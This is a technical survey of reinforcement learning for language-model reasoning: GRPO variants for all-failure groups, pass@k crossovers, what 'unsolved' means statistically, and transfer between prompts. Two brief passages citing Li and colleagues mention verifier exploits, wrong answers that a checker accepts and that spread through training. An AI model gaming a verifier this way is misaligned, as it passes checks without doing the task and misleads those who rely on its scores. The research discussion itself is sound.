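When all 16 attempts in a group fail, NGRPO gives each an advantage of −0.25, almost the same as the −0.26 that GRPO gives each failure in a group of 16 with one success. But the imaginary successful rollout that NGRPO adds has no text, so there is no success to reinforce.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces AVSPO, a method that adjusts the number of virtual rewards during training. It measures the advantage collapse rate, which is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards are all equal. When this rate exceeds a moving threshold, AVSPO adds between 1 and G virtual rewards to each of those groups, and more when the rate is higher. In an all-failure group, the virtual rewards are positive but no higher than 0.1. Their small size makes almost no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.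 In a group of 16, one virtual reward gives each failed attempt an advantage of −0.25, the same as in NGRPO, and 16 virtual rewards give about −0.79.

RL-ZVP, from Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, varies the penalty from token to token. It uses the entropy H at each position, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In an all-failure group, token t gets the advantage

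A_t = −α (H_max − H_t)

where H_max is the highest entropy in the response and α is usually 0.1. Tokens that the model was sure of get the largest penalties, and the one it was least sure of gets none. The reasoning is that uncertain tokens often begin a new line of thought, which the model may need to try again. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) also weights failures by the model's confidence. In its experiments, nearly 45% of groups of 16 failed completely early in training, and about 35% still did at the end.

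### Why a penalty does not point toward the answer

A penalty lowers the probability of a particular failed response, and the freed probability has to go somewhere. Recall that ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's responses, which is why a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Splitting that average into successes and failures gives

p E[ ∇ log π | success ] + (1 − p) E[ ∇ log π | failure ] = 0

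Pushing down a failure therefore moves the model, on average, in the direction

−E[ ∇ log π | failure ] = (p / (1 − p)) E[ ∇ log π | success ]

Penalizing failed responses pushes the model toward success on average, but only weakly. When the success probability p is 0.001, the average push is about a thousandth of what an equally weighted success would give, and when p = 0 it is zero. Each failed response still has a gradient of ordinary size, so most of what a penalty changes has nothing to do with the correct answer. For the same reason, replacing the group mean with a constant baseline lets individual failures contribute to the update but leaves the average gradient at ∇p.

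A toy model with four possible answers, each with its own parameter, shows where the probability goes. The table gives the effect of one gradient step of size 1 after the model samples answer A and the answer is assigned an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 60% | 43.8% |
| B (wrong) | 30% | 44.1% |
| C (wrong) | 9.9% | 11.9% |
| D (right) | 0.1% | 0.11% |

Nearly all the probability taken from A goes to B, the next most common mistake. With only four answers, repeated penalties would eventually make D likely, so elimination may work for multiple-choice questions. But a proof or a program has far too many wrong versions to eliminate. A failed solution also usually contains some correct steps, and a uniform penalty makes those less probable too.

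### What the penalties gained

Penalties can still improve a model's overall accuracy. Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Using NGRPO instead of GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 10.9%, and raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 60.0%, or two more problems.

Their ablation isolates the contribution of the failed groups. GRPO scored 28.3 on a metric that combines all values of k. The score was 30.5 with the imaginary rollout and tighter limits on negative updates, but without the all-failure groups. Including those groups raised it to 31.3, so they account for about a quarter of the gain over GRPO. The rest came from changes to how the method treats mixed groups.

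RL-ZVP's largest gain over GRPO was 8.61 points, on OlympiadBench with an 8-billion-parameter model. Le and colleagues also ran an ablation with a smaller model on three benchmarks, where the full method averaged 49.9% and GRPO 46.8%. Without the penalties on all-failure groups, the method averaged 47.8%, so those penalties seem to matter. But with a uniform +1 for groups that all succeed and −1 for groups that all fail, it averaged 46.9%, practically the same as GRPO. These scores come from the best checkpoint on each benchmark, and about 70% of the full method's gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

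He and colleagues report gains of 4 to 6 points for AVSPO on models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, while the collapse rate fell from 28–45% to 11–18%. The collapse rate includes groups in which every rollout succeeds, so the drop does not measure how many new prompts were solved. The training set was 500 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty, so the experiment provides little evidence about prompts that a model never solves.

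They also found that the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy across 245 runs. But those runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both the collapse rate and the accuracy.

The gains for all three methods are in benchmark accuracy. None of these figures measures how often a penalty led to a first success on a prompt the model had never solved, and the calculation above suggests that such successes would be rare for problems with long answers.

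### Exploration bonuses and pass@k objectives

Qu and colleagues also tested standard ways of making a model explore more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their hard problems and tracked how many it solved at least once in eight attempts.

The first test added a bonus for higher entropy. The bonus does not depend on correctness, so it also applies to failed groups. The number of solvable problems stayed close to that of plain GRPO. Entropy grew out of control early in training, and the model did not recover.

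The second test loosened the clipping rule for rare successes, as DAPO does. This did not make noticeably more problems solvable either, and entropy rose again. Qu and colleagues explain that a single gradient step on an unlikely response lowers the probability of the model's usual tokens without properly teaching it the new ones, so its outputs become increasingly random over training.

The third test rewarded pass@k directly instead of average success. The gradient of that objective for one prompt is

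∇(1 − (1 − p)^k) = k (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

When p is small, this is about k times the ordinary gradient, so hard prompts gain weight relative to easy ones. But it is still a multiple of ∇p, and a group without a success gives no estimate of ∇p. In the experiments, larger values of k made results worse. Qu and colleagues argue that the objective also gives wrong attempts some of the credit for a success in their group, which narrows the gap between right and wrong attempts.

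These tests used one model and did not include penalties for failure. Results also depended heavily on the clipping threshold, so other settings might do somewhat better. Still, none of the three changes tells the model which failed attempts were closer to a solution, as partial credit can, or gives it part of one, as a hint does. (Qu and colleagues also tried mixing in easier problems, which is a test of learning from other prompts.)

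### Which settings the argument depends on

Anyone who wants to argue from the missing gradient first needs to know how the run was set up.

| Setting | The reward gradient is zero if | It may not be zero if |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Every failure gets the same reward | Tests passed, formatting or length affect the reward |
| Baseline | It is the mean of the prompt's own group | It is a batch mean, a constant or a value network's prediction |
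| Groups with equal rewards | Their advantages stay at zero | The method adds penalties or virtual rewards |
| Responses in the group | All are new rollouts | Some are stored successes or solutions from a teacher |

The exact text of each prompt also matters when interpreting a training log, because some rollouts may start from a hint, a worked example or the verifier's feedback. If the log groups these rollouts under the original problem, it can show reward for a problem the model never solved without help.

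The settings have to cover the whole run. In the successful DELTA run, the long final phase used an ordinary all-or-nothing reward, and in the Q experiment the worked examples had disappeared by the end. A configuration file from the last step would not include the DELTA warm-up or the worked examples. The starting point also matters, because if someone counts the warm-up as a separate run, the base model for the second phase is the warmed-up model, which may already solve a few puzzles.

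The penalty for moving away from an earlier model and the number of passes over each batch can also let failed groups affect training, even though the reward gradient from those groups stays at zero. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this happens when a run takes several passes over the same batch. An all-failure group contributes nothing in the first pass, but once the other groups have changed the model, the penalty on that group pulls the model back toward the version that generated the rollouts. This pull does not depend on which answers were right, so any first success it caused would count as drift. In one experiment where about 90% of groups failed at the start, removing the groups with equal rewards made GRPO do substantially worse.

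Some methods that break the first premise weaken the argument more than others. Partial credit, hints and teacher solutions can steer a model toward correct answers, so they may be enough to explain a first success in a run that used them. Penalties alone make the own-prompt term nonzero, but its average push toward success is still proportional to p. When a problem has a long answer and a tiny p, the first success is still more likely to come from luck, other prompts or drift.

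## What it means that the base model never solved a problem

The missing-gradient argument assumes that the base model had a negligible chance of solving the prompt. The evidence is usually a count, such as no successes in 128 attempts. How well that count supports the assumption depends on how many attempts the prompt gets during training, and on the sampling settings and answer checks used to get the count.

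### Three meanings of "unsolved"

A claim that the base model never solved a problem can mean any of three things:

- None of n samples succeeded.
- The success probability p is so small that the run would probably have produced no success if the model had never changed.
- Success is impossible, so p is exactly 0.

Researchers observe only that n samples failed, but the argument depends on p being negligible for the run in question. p is rarely 0, although the word "ceiling" suggests that it is. A language model gives every token some probability, so any solution that fits within the length limit has a positive probability. Yue and colleagues note that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

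A success probability of exactly zero mostly comes from the setup. Every solution may be longer than the limit, or the reference answer may be in a form that the verifier can never match. Top-p sampling can also cause it. With a threshold of 0.95, the sampler picks only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so a solution that needs a less likely token can't appear. If the evaluation uses this cutoff and training doesn't, a problem that was impossible in the evaluation has a small chance of being solved in training.

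A series of failures does put an upper bound on p. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 128 attempts at a problem fail, we can be 95% confident only that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is below 2.3%. If p were 2.3%, a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success 31% of the time.

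| Base samples, all failures | p could be as high as | Chance of this result if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 96% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 85% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% | about one in a billion |

Statistical modeling does not remove this limit. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares a problem with p = 0.001 to one with p = 0.00001. Both will probably show no success in 256 samples, but the chance of at least one success in 4,096 samples is 98% for the first and 4% for the second. Yang fitted a statistical model to 256 samples for each of 3,000 problems and used it to predict how trained models would compare with their base model at 4,096 samples. The prediction had the wrong sign for two of the five trained models. The error bars contained the true values but were about ten times as wide as the effects.

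### When luck is enough

Suppose p is 0.5%. The prompt has a 53% chance of showing 0 successes in 128 base samples. Over 800 training rollouts, say 50 groups of 16, the chance of at least one success is 98%, even if the model has learned nothing. Anyone who looked only at the counts could mistake this for a problem that the model learned to solve during training.

At p = 0.5%, the chance of a success falls to 15% with 32 rollouts instead of 800. So whether p is negligible also depends on the number of rollouts, R, which varies a lot between runs. A typical question in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training got only 16 or 32 rollouts. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained on only 100 prompts, so each got an average of 192 rollouts, enough for a 62% chance of a success at the same p.

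The upper bound on p also determines how many base samples are needed to rule out luck. After n failures, the chance that R further attempts by an unchanged model include a success could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(R/n). For 128 base samples and 32 rollouts, that is 53%. Getting it below 5% takes about 58 base samples for every training rollout, or nearly 1,900 for a prompt with 32 rollouts. This is a worst case, since most prompts with 128 failures have a p well below 2.3%. But a p of 0.5% is realistic, because the base model's later success rate was 0.6% on problems that Qu and colleagues had selected because it had failed them 128 times.

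Selecting prompts for their failures makes such cases common. If 1,000 prompts each have a success probability of p = 0.5%, about 526 of them will show no success in 128 samples. About 78 of those 526 will then produce at least one success in 32 rollouts each.

### What the KL penalty allows

The usual penalty for moving away from the base model is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over the trained model's own responses. A run with this penalty tries to maximize

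E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, derive the policy with the highest possible value:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

With 0/1 rewards, this multiplies the probability of every success by e^(1/β) and leaves the failures alone, and a final rescaling makes the total 1 again. Adding up all the successes gives the trained model's success probability q:

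logit q = logit p + 1/β

where logit p is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

If p is exactly 0, then q is also 0, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. But if p is positive, however small, q can be close to 1 when β is small enough. For example, p = 10⁻⁶ has log-odds of about −13.8. With β = 0.1, the log-odds rise by 10 and q is about 2%. With β = 0.05, they rise by 20 and q is 99.8%. Yang's training runs mostly used β = 0.001, for which the optimal policy would almost always solve any problem with p above about 10⁻⁴³⁰.

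*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this optimum as a filter, because it raises the total probability of accepted responses without changing their proportions. If nine in ten of the base model's rare accepted responses are exploits, nine in ten will be exploits at the optimum too. The paper also explains that real training departs from the formula because it takes gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty.

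The formula also treats every reward as known, however rare the response that earns it, whereas GRPO has to sample a success first. At p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, the optimal policy solves the problem practically every time, but 32 rollouts from the base model have only a 0.003% chance of containing a success. In practice, then, finite sampling sets the limit on hard problems, not the KL penalty.

### What distorts the count

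The number of base-model successes also depends on the evaluation, because a low token limit can cut off solutions the model would have finished. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three token limits. Responses that hit the limit before giving an answer counted as failures.

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | DeepScaleR responses cut off | Result at larger numbers of attempts |
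|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | DeepScaleR stays ahead |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | It appears to fall behind, but the evidence is weak |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | It falls behind, with statistical support |

At the lowest limit, much of the trained model's apparent advantage came from the base model running out of tokens. A low limit can also hurt trained models. On programming problems, both trained models that Yang tested beat their base model on the first attempt with 8,000 tokens, but with 2,000 tokens they fell behind it at every number of attempts. Raising the limit doesn't always help, because some models often don't stop. Qwen2.5-1.5B ran past the limit in 78% of its responses at 8,000 tokens and in 77% at 32,000.

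Measured success also depends on the sampling temperature. Chaudhry's base model solved 67.3% of the test problems when it always took the most probable next token, but only 42.5% on average when it sampled at temperature 1. After GRPO training on one of the prompt sets, the figures were 77.8% and 76.3%, so the gain from training was about 10 points without sampling and 34 with it. But a low temperature can hide rare successes, as Chen and colleagues found with Codex. Yue and colleagues, Yang, and Deng and colleagues all evaluated at temperature 0.6, while the training runs by Yang and Chaudhry sampled at 1.0. Predicting what a base model would have done in training requires sampling it with the training settings.

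Answer formats can make solvable problems look unsolved. Chaudhry's original checker required an exact answer line and rejected common variants, such as an answer in bold type. It marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong in 49,600 responses. Of the 2,843 problems it labeled hard, 23.6% had correct answers in a rejected format. Base models are especially prone to this because they have had less practice with the expected format. Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison with trained models fair, and report that the base models' responses were often badly formatted or nonsensical. One of Chaudhry's control runs rewarded the model only for stating a final answer in time, whether or not it was correct, and accuracy at temperature 1 rose from 42.5% to 60.3%.

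Lucky guesses push the count up instead. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If every failed solution ended in a random number from that range, 2,048 attempts would include a correct guess 87% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but after that many attempts a correct final number is weak evidence of a solution. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on AIME 2024. The base model had reached the correct answer to seven questions in less than 5% of its attempts. They set one question aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. For the trained model, the figure was four of six. They consider guessing much less of a problem for code, which has to pass every test.

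### Do trained models solve more problems?

Yue and colleagues used pass@k curves to argue for a ceiling, because the base models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Even trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead of their base model fell behind with more attempts. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

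Yang asks how solid these crossovers are. Estimates of pass@k for neighboring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves really cross. Yang instead computes the difference between the trained and base models on the same problems,

D(k) = pass@k (trained) − pass@k (base)

and a band that contains the whole true curve with 95% confidence. A crossover counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

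By this standard, most of the published crossovers are uncertain. Yang tested nine public models at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves of all four visibly crossed their base model's between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of the nine models met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. But these tests often had little power. For one model, the test would have detected a real loss of the estimated size only about a fifth of the time, so a nonsignificant result there is weak evidence that the model kept its coverage.

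For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, and drew 128 samples per problem from each model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
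| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The last column can be calculated from Yang's other figures, because at 128 attempts the change in pass@k is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by 1,060. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models had statistically supported crossovers, but neither 7-billion-parameter model did. Cut-off responses can't explain the smaller models' losses, because the length limit cut off 7.8% of the base model's responses and less than 1% of theirs.

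### Problems gained and problems lost

Every trained model solved some problems that its base model had failed 128 times, but luck would produce some of these even without training. Suppose the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had attempted every problem another 128 times. It had solved 27 problems exactly once in the first set of attempts. For each of these, its chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/128, which gives a 37% chance of 128 straight failures, so about 10 of the 27 would go unsolved the second time. So would about 3 of the 22 problems that it had solved twice, and perhaps one of the rest, for a total of about 14. About as many problems would be solved only in the second set, because the two sets of samples are interchangeable.

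This estimate is rough, but DeepScaleR and ProRL newly solved 12 and 11 problems, no more than it predicts. The count alone doesn't show whether any particular problem was solved by luck. A rise from 0 to 1 success in 128 attempts may well be luck, but a rise from 0 to 60 is not.

The 33 losses, in contrast, are more than twice as many as expected by chance. Yang calls these problems "locked" and attributes the crossovers to them because they outnumber the gains, even though they make up only about 3% of the problems. Removing them from the dataset eliminates the deficit, though at 128 attempts this is true by construction. Across the model pairs with a crossover, 2% to 3% of problems were locked.

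More than 99% of the responses to locked problems ended normally with a final answer. On the competition problems, just over half gave the same wrong answer. In about half the cases where Yang could make the comparison, that answer was also the base model's most common mistake. On one problem with the correct answer 179/250, the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang also had ProRL continue from the beginning of the base model's correct solutions. It never reached a correct answer from the first 128 tokens, and did so only 17% of the time from the first 4,096.

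Some locked problems could be solved with more attempts. Yang drew more samples for 22 problems that ProRL had failed 256 times in an earlier test. Nine were solved at least once, while the other 13 still had no success after 4,352 attempts. The nine presumably had a small but positive success rate all along, much like base-model problems that look unsolved after 128 samples.

Even knowing the base model's exact success rate p would not be enough to predict how often the trained model succeeds. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Among the 27 problems that the base model solved once, those that DeepScaleR or ProRL still solved typically had a success rate seven times higher than before. Yang's statistical tests show that such differences are too large and consistent to be sampling noise.

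To test many more attempts, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 problems and tested it on 3,000 others. Each model made 4,096 attempts at each of the hardest 700. Models trained with four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind by 10 to 17 problems at 4,096. Only one of the four crossovers met Yang's criterion, and the deficits at 4,096 attempts were within the error bands. A model trained instead to imitate written solutions was ahead of the base model by 24 problems, a statistically significant difference.

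GRPO also made the model's answers less varied. In 256 attempts, the base model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem, while the GRPO models gave about 4 and the imitation model about 9. On one probability question, the base model found the exact answer once in 256 attempts and most often gave a plausible approximation. The imitation model found the exact answer 39 times. The GRPO models never found it and gave the approximation in more than 80% of their responses.

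Yang attributes this to groups without a success, in which GRPO supposedly reinforces the most common wrong answer. But such groups have no reward gradient, and all but a few of the test problems were absent from the training set. The models must have learned these wrong answers mainly from training on other problems, and the same applies to the gains. Because these comparisons use test problems, they measure what carries over from training and provide no direct evidence about the effect of reward on a problem the model trains on.

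### Better results without wider coverage

GRPO can outperform a simpler method without solving any problem that the base model could not solve. In October 2026, Chaudhry compared it with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses from the base model, keeps those the verifier accepts, and trains the model to imitate them. The task was to solve arithmetic puzzles by applying several filters and transformations to a range of integers and reporting a single number, such as the median of what remains. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same sets of up to 100 prompts.

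GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on 300 test problems, depending on the prompt set. Most of its improvement over the base model came from the hardest third of the problems, where the base model solved 29% and the GRPO models solved 41% to 58%. Rejection sampling improved accuracy only a little when the model took the most probable token at each step. Repeating it three times, each time with fresh samples from the latest model, closed about 30% of the gap on one prompt set.

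With 64 attempts on 100 of the test problems, however, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. The results fit that conclusion, but the experiment could hardly have shown a wider range, because the base model left only two of the 100 problems unsolved.

### Evidence that training can expand the range

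Deng and colleagues selected the AIME problems that a Qwen2.5 model had failed in all 2,048 attempts, then trained the same model on other mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO reached a pass@1024 of 12.5% to 25% on the selected problems, depending on the model size and the year of the competition. Their method, RAPO, reached up to 47.9%. It reverses the direction of the KL penalty, which then penalizes the model more for dropping the base model's responses than for adding new ones.

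These results come from very few problems: the base models' overall scores imply at most 6 to 11 per selection. The base model scores zero on them because they were selected for its failures, and Deng and colleagues report no fresh samples from it. After 2,048 failures, p could still be as high as 0.15%, which would give the unchanged base model a 78% chance of at least one success in another 1,024 attempts. A model can also guess the correct answer to this kind of problem. On the full set of AIME 2024 problems, the larger GRPO model scored 74.4% against its base model's 77.7%, so it lost more on the other problems than it gained on the selected ones.

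Other experiments don't support Deng and colleagues' claim that the usual KL penalty is the main reason trained models stay within the base model's range. Yang made the penalty ten times weaker in one GRPO run, and the model still fell behind at around 200 attempts. Chaudhry used no penalty and saw no gain in pass@64. RAPO may still help, but probably not by removing a limit imposed by the penalty.

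ProRL is the best-known case for expansion. Its developers argue that long training across many kinds of tasks widens the range of problems a model can solve. In Yang's retest, it solved 11 competition problems that the base model had failed 128 times each, but failed 33 that the base model had solved. This counts against a general expansion in competition mathematics but doesn't test the claim for other kinds of tasks. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, Yang found no supported crossover for ProRL.

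AceReason-7B gained 22 problems and lost 14, a difference that could easily be chance. It stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128, but only its lead at up to 33 attempts is statistically supported.

The DELTA experiment is still the clearest counterexample to a fixed ceiling, because luck with a few puzzles could not explain a rise from no successes to nearly 100%. However, that run depended on partial credit.

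## Learning carried over from other prompts

Reward from other prompts can affect a prompt on which every attempt fails, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update that makes the model better at one problem also changes its responses to every other problem. This can raise or lower the chance of a first success on a hard problem.

### How reward on one prompt changes another

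Suppose training follows the exact gradient of J, the average reward over N training prompts, in very small steps. The log-probability of a response y to a prompt x then changes at the rate

d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ_x′ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The sum runs over all N training prompts x′, including x itself. For each one, y′ is a random response from the current model and r(x′, y′) is its reward. Cov is the covariance of the two quantities in brackets over the model's possible responses to x′. K is the tangent kernel, the dot product of two gradients with respect to the parameters:

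K((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)

A step that makes y′ a more probable response to x′ makes y a more probable response to x if K is positive, and a less probable one if K is negative.

Li and colleagues use the formula to study how prompts influence each other, and credit it to earlier work on fine-tuning. The formula follows from the policy gradient. A small step changes log π(y | x) by the dot product of ∇ log π(y | x) with the step, and the step is an average of reward times ∇ log π(y′ | x′). The change is therefore the average of r times K, where K is the dot product of the two gradients. Since ∇ log π averages to zero over a prompt's responses, K does too, so the average of r times K equals their covariance.

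The covariance for a prompt x′ is positive when the responses most similar to y, as measured by K, earn reward more often than the others. Training on x′ neither strengthens nor weakens a habit that is equally common in the successes and failures on x′. Responses can be similar without having the same final answer. The gradient of a response is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so two solutions can have a large K because they share a step, such as checking a result by substitution.

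The own-prompt term is the one with x′ = x. If the model can't succeed on x, the reward there is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero. If the model can succeed with a small probability p, the term equals p times the average of K over the successful responses, so it shrinks with p. Training estimates the covariance from one group of rollouts. Under Dr. GRPO, this estimate is the covariance within the group, which is zero when every rollout fails. All of the reward-driven change then comes from the other N − 1 prompts.

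Averaging the formula over the correct responses to x gives the growth rate of log p, so p grows exponentially when transfer from other prompts is steady. If training on other prompts raises log p by 0.02 per step for 200 steps, p grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A prompt that starts at p = 0.0001 ends at about 0.0055, and the chance that a group of 16 contains a success rises from 0.16% to about 8%.

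The formula is not exact for Adam, the optimizer that most training runs use, because Adam rescales each parameter's step and carries over momentum from earlier steps. But Li and colleagues point out that the cross-prompt terms vanish under any of these optimizers if each prompt has its own parameters. With small models, researchers can therefore run a clean control by training a separate copy of the network on each prompt and checking which effects disappear.

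### A two-prompt example

Suppose a model has two parameters and is given two prompts, one easy and one hard, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model starts with a success probability of 0.5 on the easy prompt and 0.001 on the hard one. Let u be the unit vector in parameter space that raises the log-odds of the right answer to the easy prompt, and let v be the corresponding unit vector for the hard prompt. In the aligned case u · v = 0.6, and in the opposed case u · v = −0.6.

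The model samples a group of answers for each prompt, and half succeed on the easy prompt while all fail on the hard one. ∇ log π is (1 − p) times the prompt's direction for a right answer and −p times that direction for a wrong one. In the aligned case, K between the right answers to the hard and easy prompts is 0.999 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.30. K between the right answer to the hard prompt and the wrong answer to the easy one is about −0.30. Reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Dividing by two, the number of prompts, gives 0.075.

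| | Aligned | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| K with the right answer to the easy prompt | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| K with the wrong answer to the easy prompt | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Covariance of reward and K | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Change in log-probability of the right answer to the hard prompt, for one step of size 1 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Success probability on the hard prompt once the easy one reaches 99% | 1.6% | 0.006% |
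| Chance of a success in a group of 16 at that point | 22% | 0.1% |

The last two rows assume that the hard prompt keeps failing until then, so all the updates lie along u. The hard prompt's log-odds therefore change by 0.6 times as much as the easy prompt's, or by −0.6 times as much in the opposed case. Going from 50% to 99% raises the easy prompt's log-odds by 4.6, so the hard prompt's log-odds rise or fall by 2.8, which multiplies or divides its odds by about 16. Before training, a group of 16 attempts at the hard prompt had a 1.6% chance of including a success.

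Even with the exact gradient instead of samples, the hard prompt's own term would have been only about 0.0005 at the first step, 150 times smaller than the easy prompt's effect. But the easy prompt's effect shrinks as the model learns to solve it, because a group in which every rollout succeeds has no gradient either.

In a real network, alignment can be weak even between problems of the same kind. Li and colleagues computed the gradients for a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The gradients for the correct answers to different problems had an average cosine of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Practice on one product should therefore do little for another. (A wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem reached 0.29, which matters for how exploits spread.)

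### Practice that uses the same skill

The clearest case of transfer to problems with no reward comes from a graph puzzle in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* Several branches leave a central node. The prompt lists all the connections, and the model has to write out the path from the center to a given end point. When the graph had ten branches and paths of length ten, none of the four training methods ever got a reward starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

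Mixing in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches and paths of length five, raised accuracy on the large graphs to about 85%, still using Dr. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward and groups of only five rollouts. A model trained only on the smaller graphs reached about 65% on the large ones, without ever receiving a reward on them. At that success rate, all five rollouts in a group would fail only about 0.5% of the time, so the large graphs would provide a strong gradient as soon as training included them.

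Two other kinds of easy graph did not help: one with two branches and paths of length five, and one with five branches and paths of length two. In each case the model learned the easy half of the mixture and the average training reward stalled near 0.5. The responses suggest why. After practice with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of a large graph before settling on an answer. With paths of length two, it could look up the answer directly in the list of connections, and it showed no sign of backtracking on larger graphs. The five-by-five graphs require the model both to follow a branch to its end and to go back and try another when that branch is wrong.

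When the researchers mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, training reward rose to 1.0 and the model solved the large graphs too. The unhelpful graphs did not stop the model from learning from the useful ones, at least in this task. The researchers conclude that including every available level of difficulty is safer than guessing which one will transfer.

They also tried giving step-by-step rewards on the large graphs, using models that could already solve them to estimate whether each step had improved the chances of success. This produced nonzero advantages for 50% to 60% of the steps, but the trained model never solved a large graph, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. A gradient on the large graphs was therefore not enough by itself, whereas training on smaller graphs had led to success without one.

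The effect on unsolved problems has been much smaller in ordinary mathematics. Qin, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the MATH dataset with GRPO and sampled 64 solutions per problem at a range of temperatures (*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, 2025). After GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only two previously unsolved problems in a subset of the training set and none in the test set. They call this limit the coverage wall.

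Transfer helped a lot on problems of medium difficulty. Test gains, which must have carried over from other problems, reached about 35 percentage points on problems that the model had initially solved about 60% of the time. The largest gain on training problems was about 45 points, for problems that had started at about 40%. This larger gain from a lower starting rate suggests that reward on the problem itself also helps, but only where the model already has some successes.

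Qin and colleagues also used a language model to check each solution for a correct plan (all the essential steps) and then for correct execution. Training improved execution more than planning. It removed many elementary arithmetic and logic errors but hardly reduced mistakes about high-school mathematics. Making fewer elementary errors helps on any problem where the model already finds the right approach some of the time, but it helps less where the model never does.

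To find out when reinforcement learning can solve problems on which every attempt had failed, Qin and colleagues built an artificial task. The model has to work out a hidden sequence of actions from the problem statement and then apply them one by one to a starting state. Its pretraining data contain a misleading cue that correlates with the right action but stops being reliable in the reinforcement learning data. GRPO raised pass@128 only slightly at first, but the gain grew when the researchers removed the cue, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as much reinforcement learning data. More data gives the model more chances to practice each action in different combinations, which is one way that training on solved problems can help with unsolved ones. Qin and colleagues caution that such a small task is easier to solve by repeated sampling than real mathematics.

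### Counting first successes during training

Benchmarks can show that learning carries over to new problems, but not whether it produces first successes during training. That can be tested by comparing how many prompts a training run solves at least once with how many the base model solves given the same number of samples. If prompts did not affect each other, the model would behave like the base model on each unsolved prompt until it first solved that prompt, so the two counts would be equal on average. Any difference between the averages must come from other prompts or from drift.

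He, Fried and Welleck (2025) made this comparison in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, using 9,600 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover for a single pass over the data, with 32 attempts per theorem. The model therefore attempted each theorem without having been rewarded on it earlier during the run.

| Training | Theorems solved at least once | Difference |
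|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7,707 | |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 | +153 |
| GRPO with two updates per batch | 8,008 | +301 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 8,023 | +316 |
| Both changes | 8,065 | +358 |

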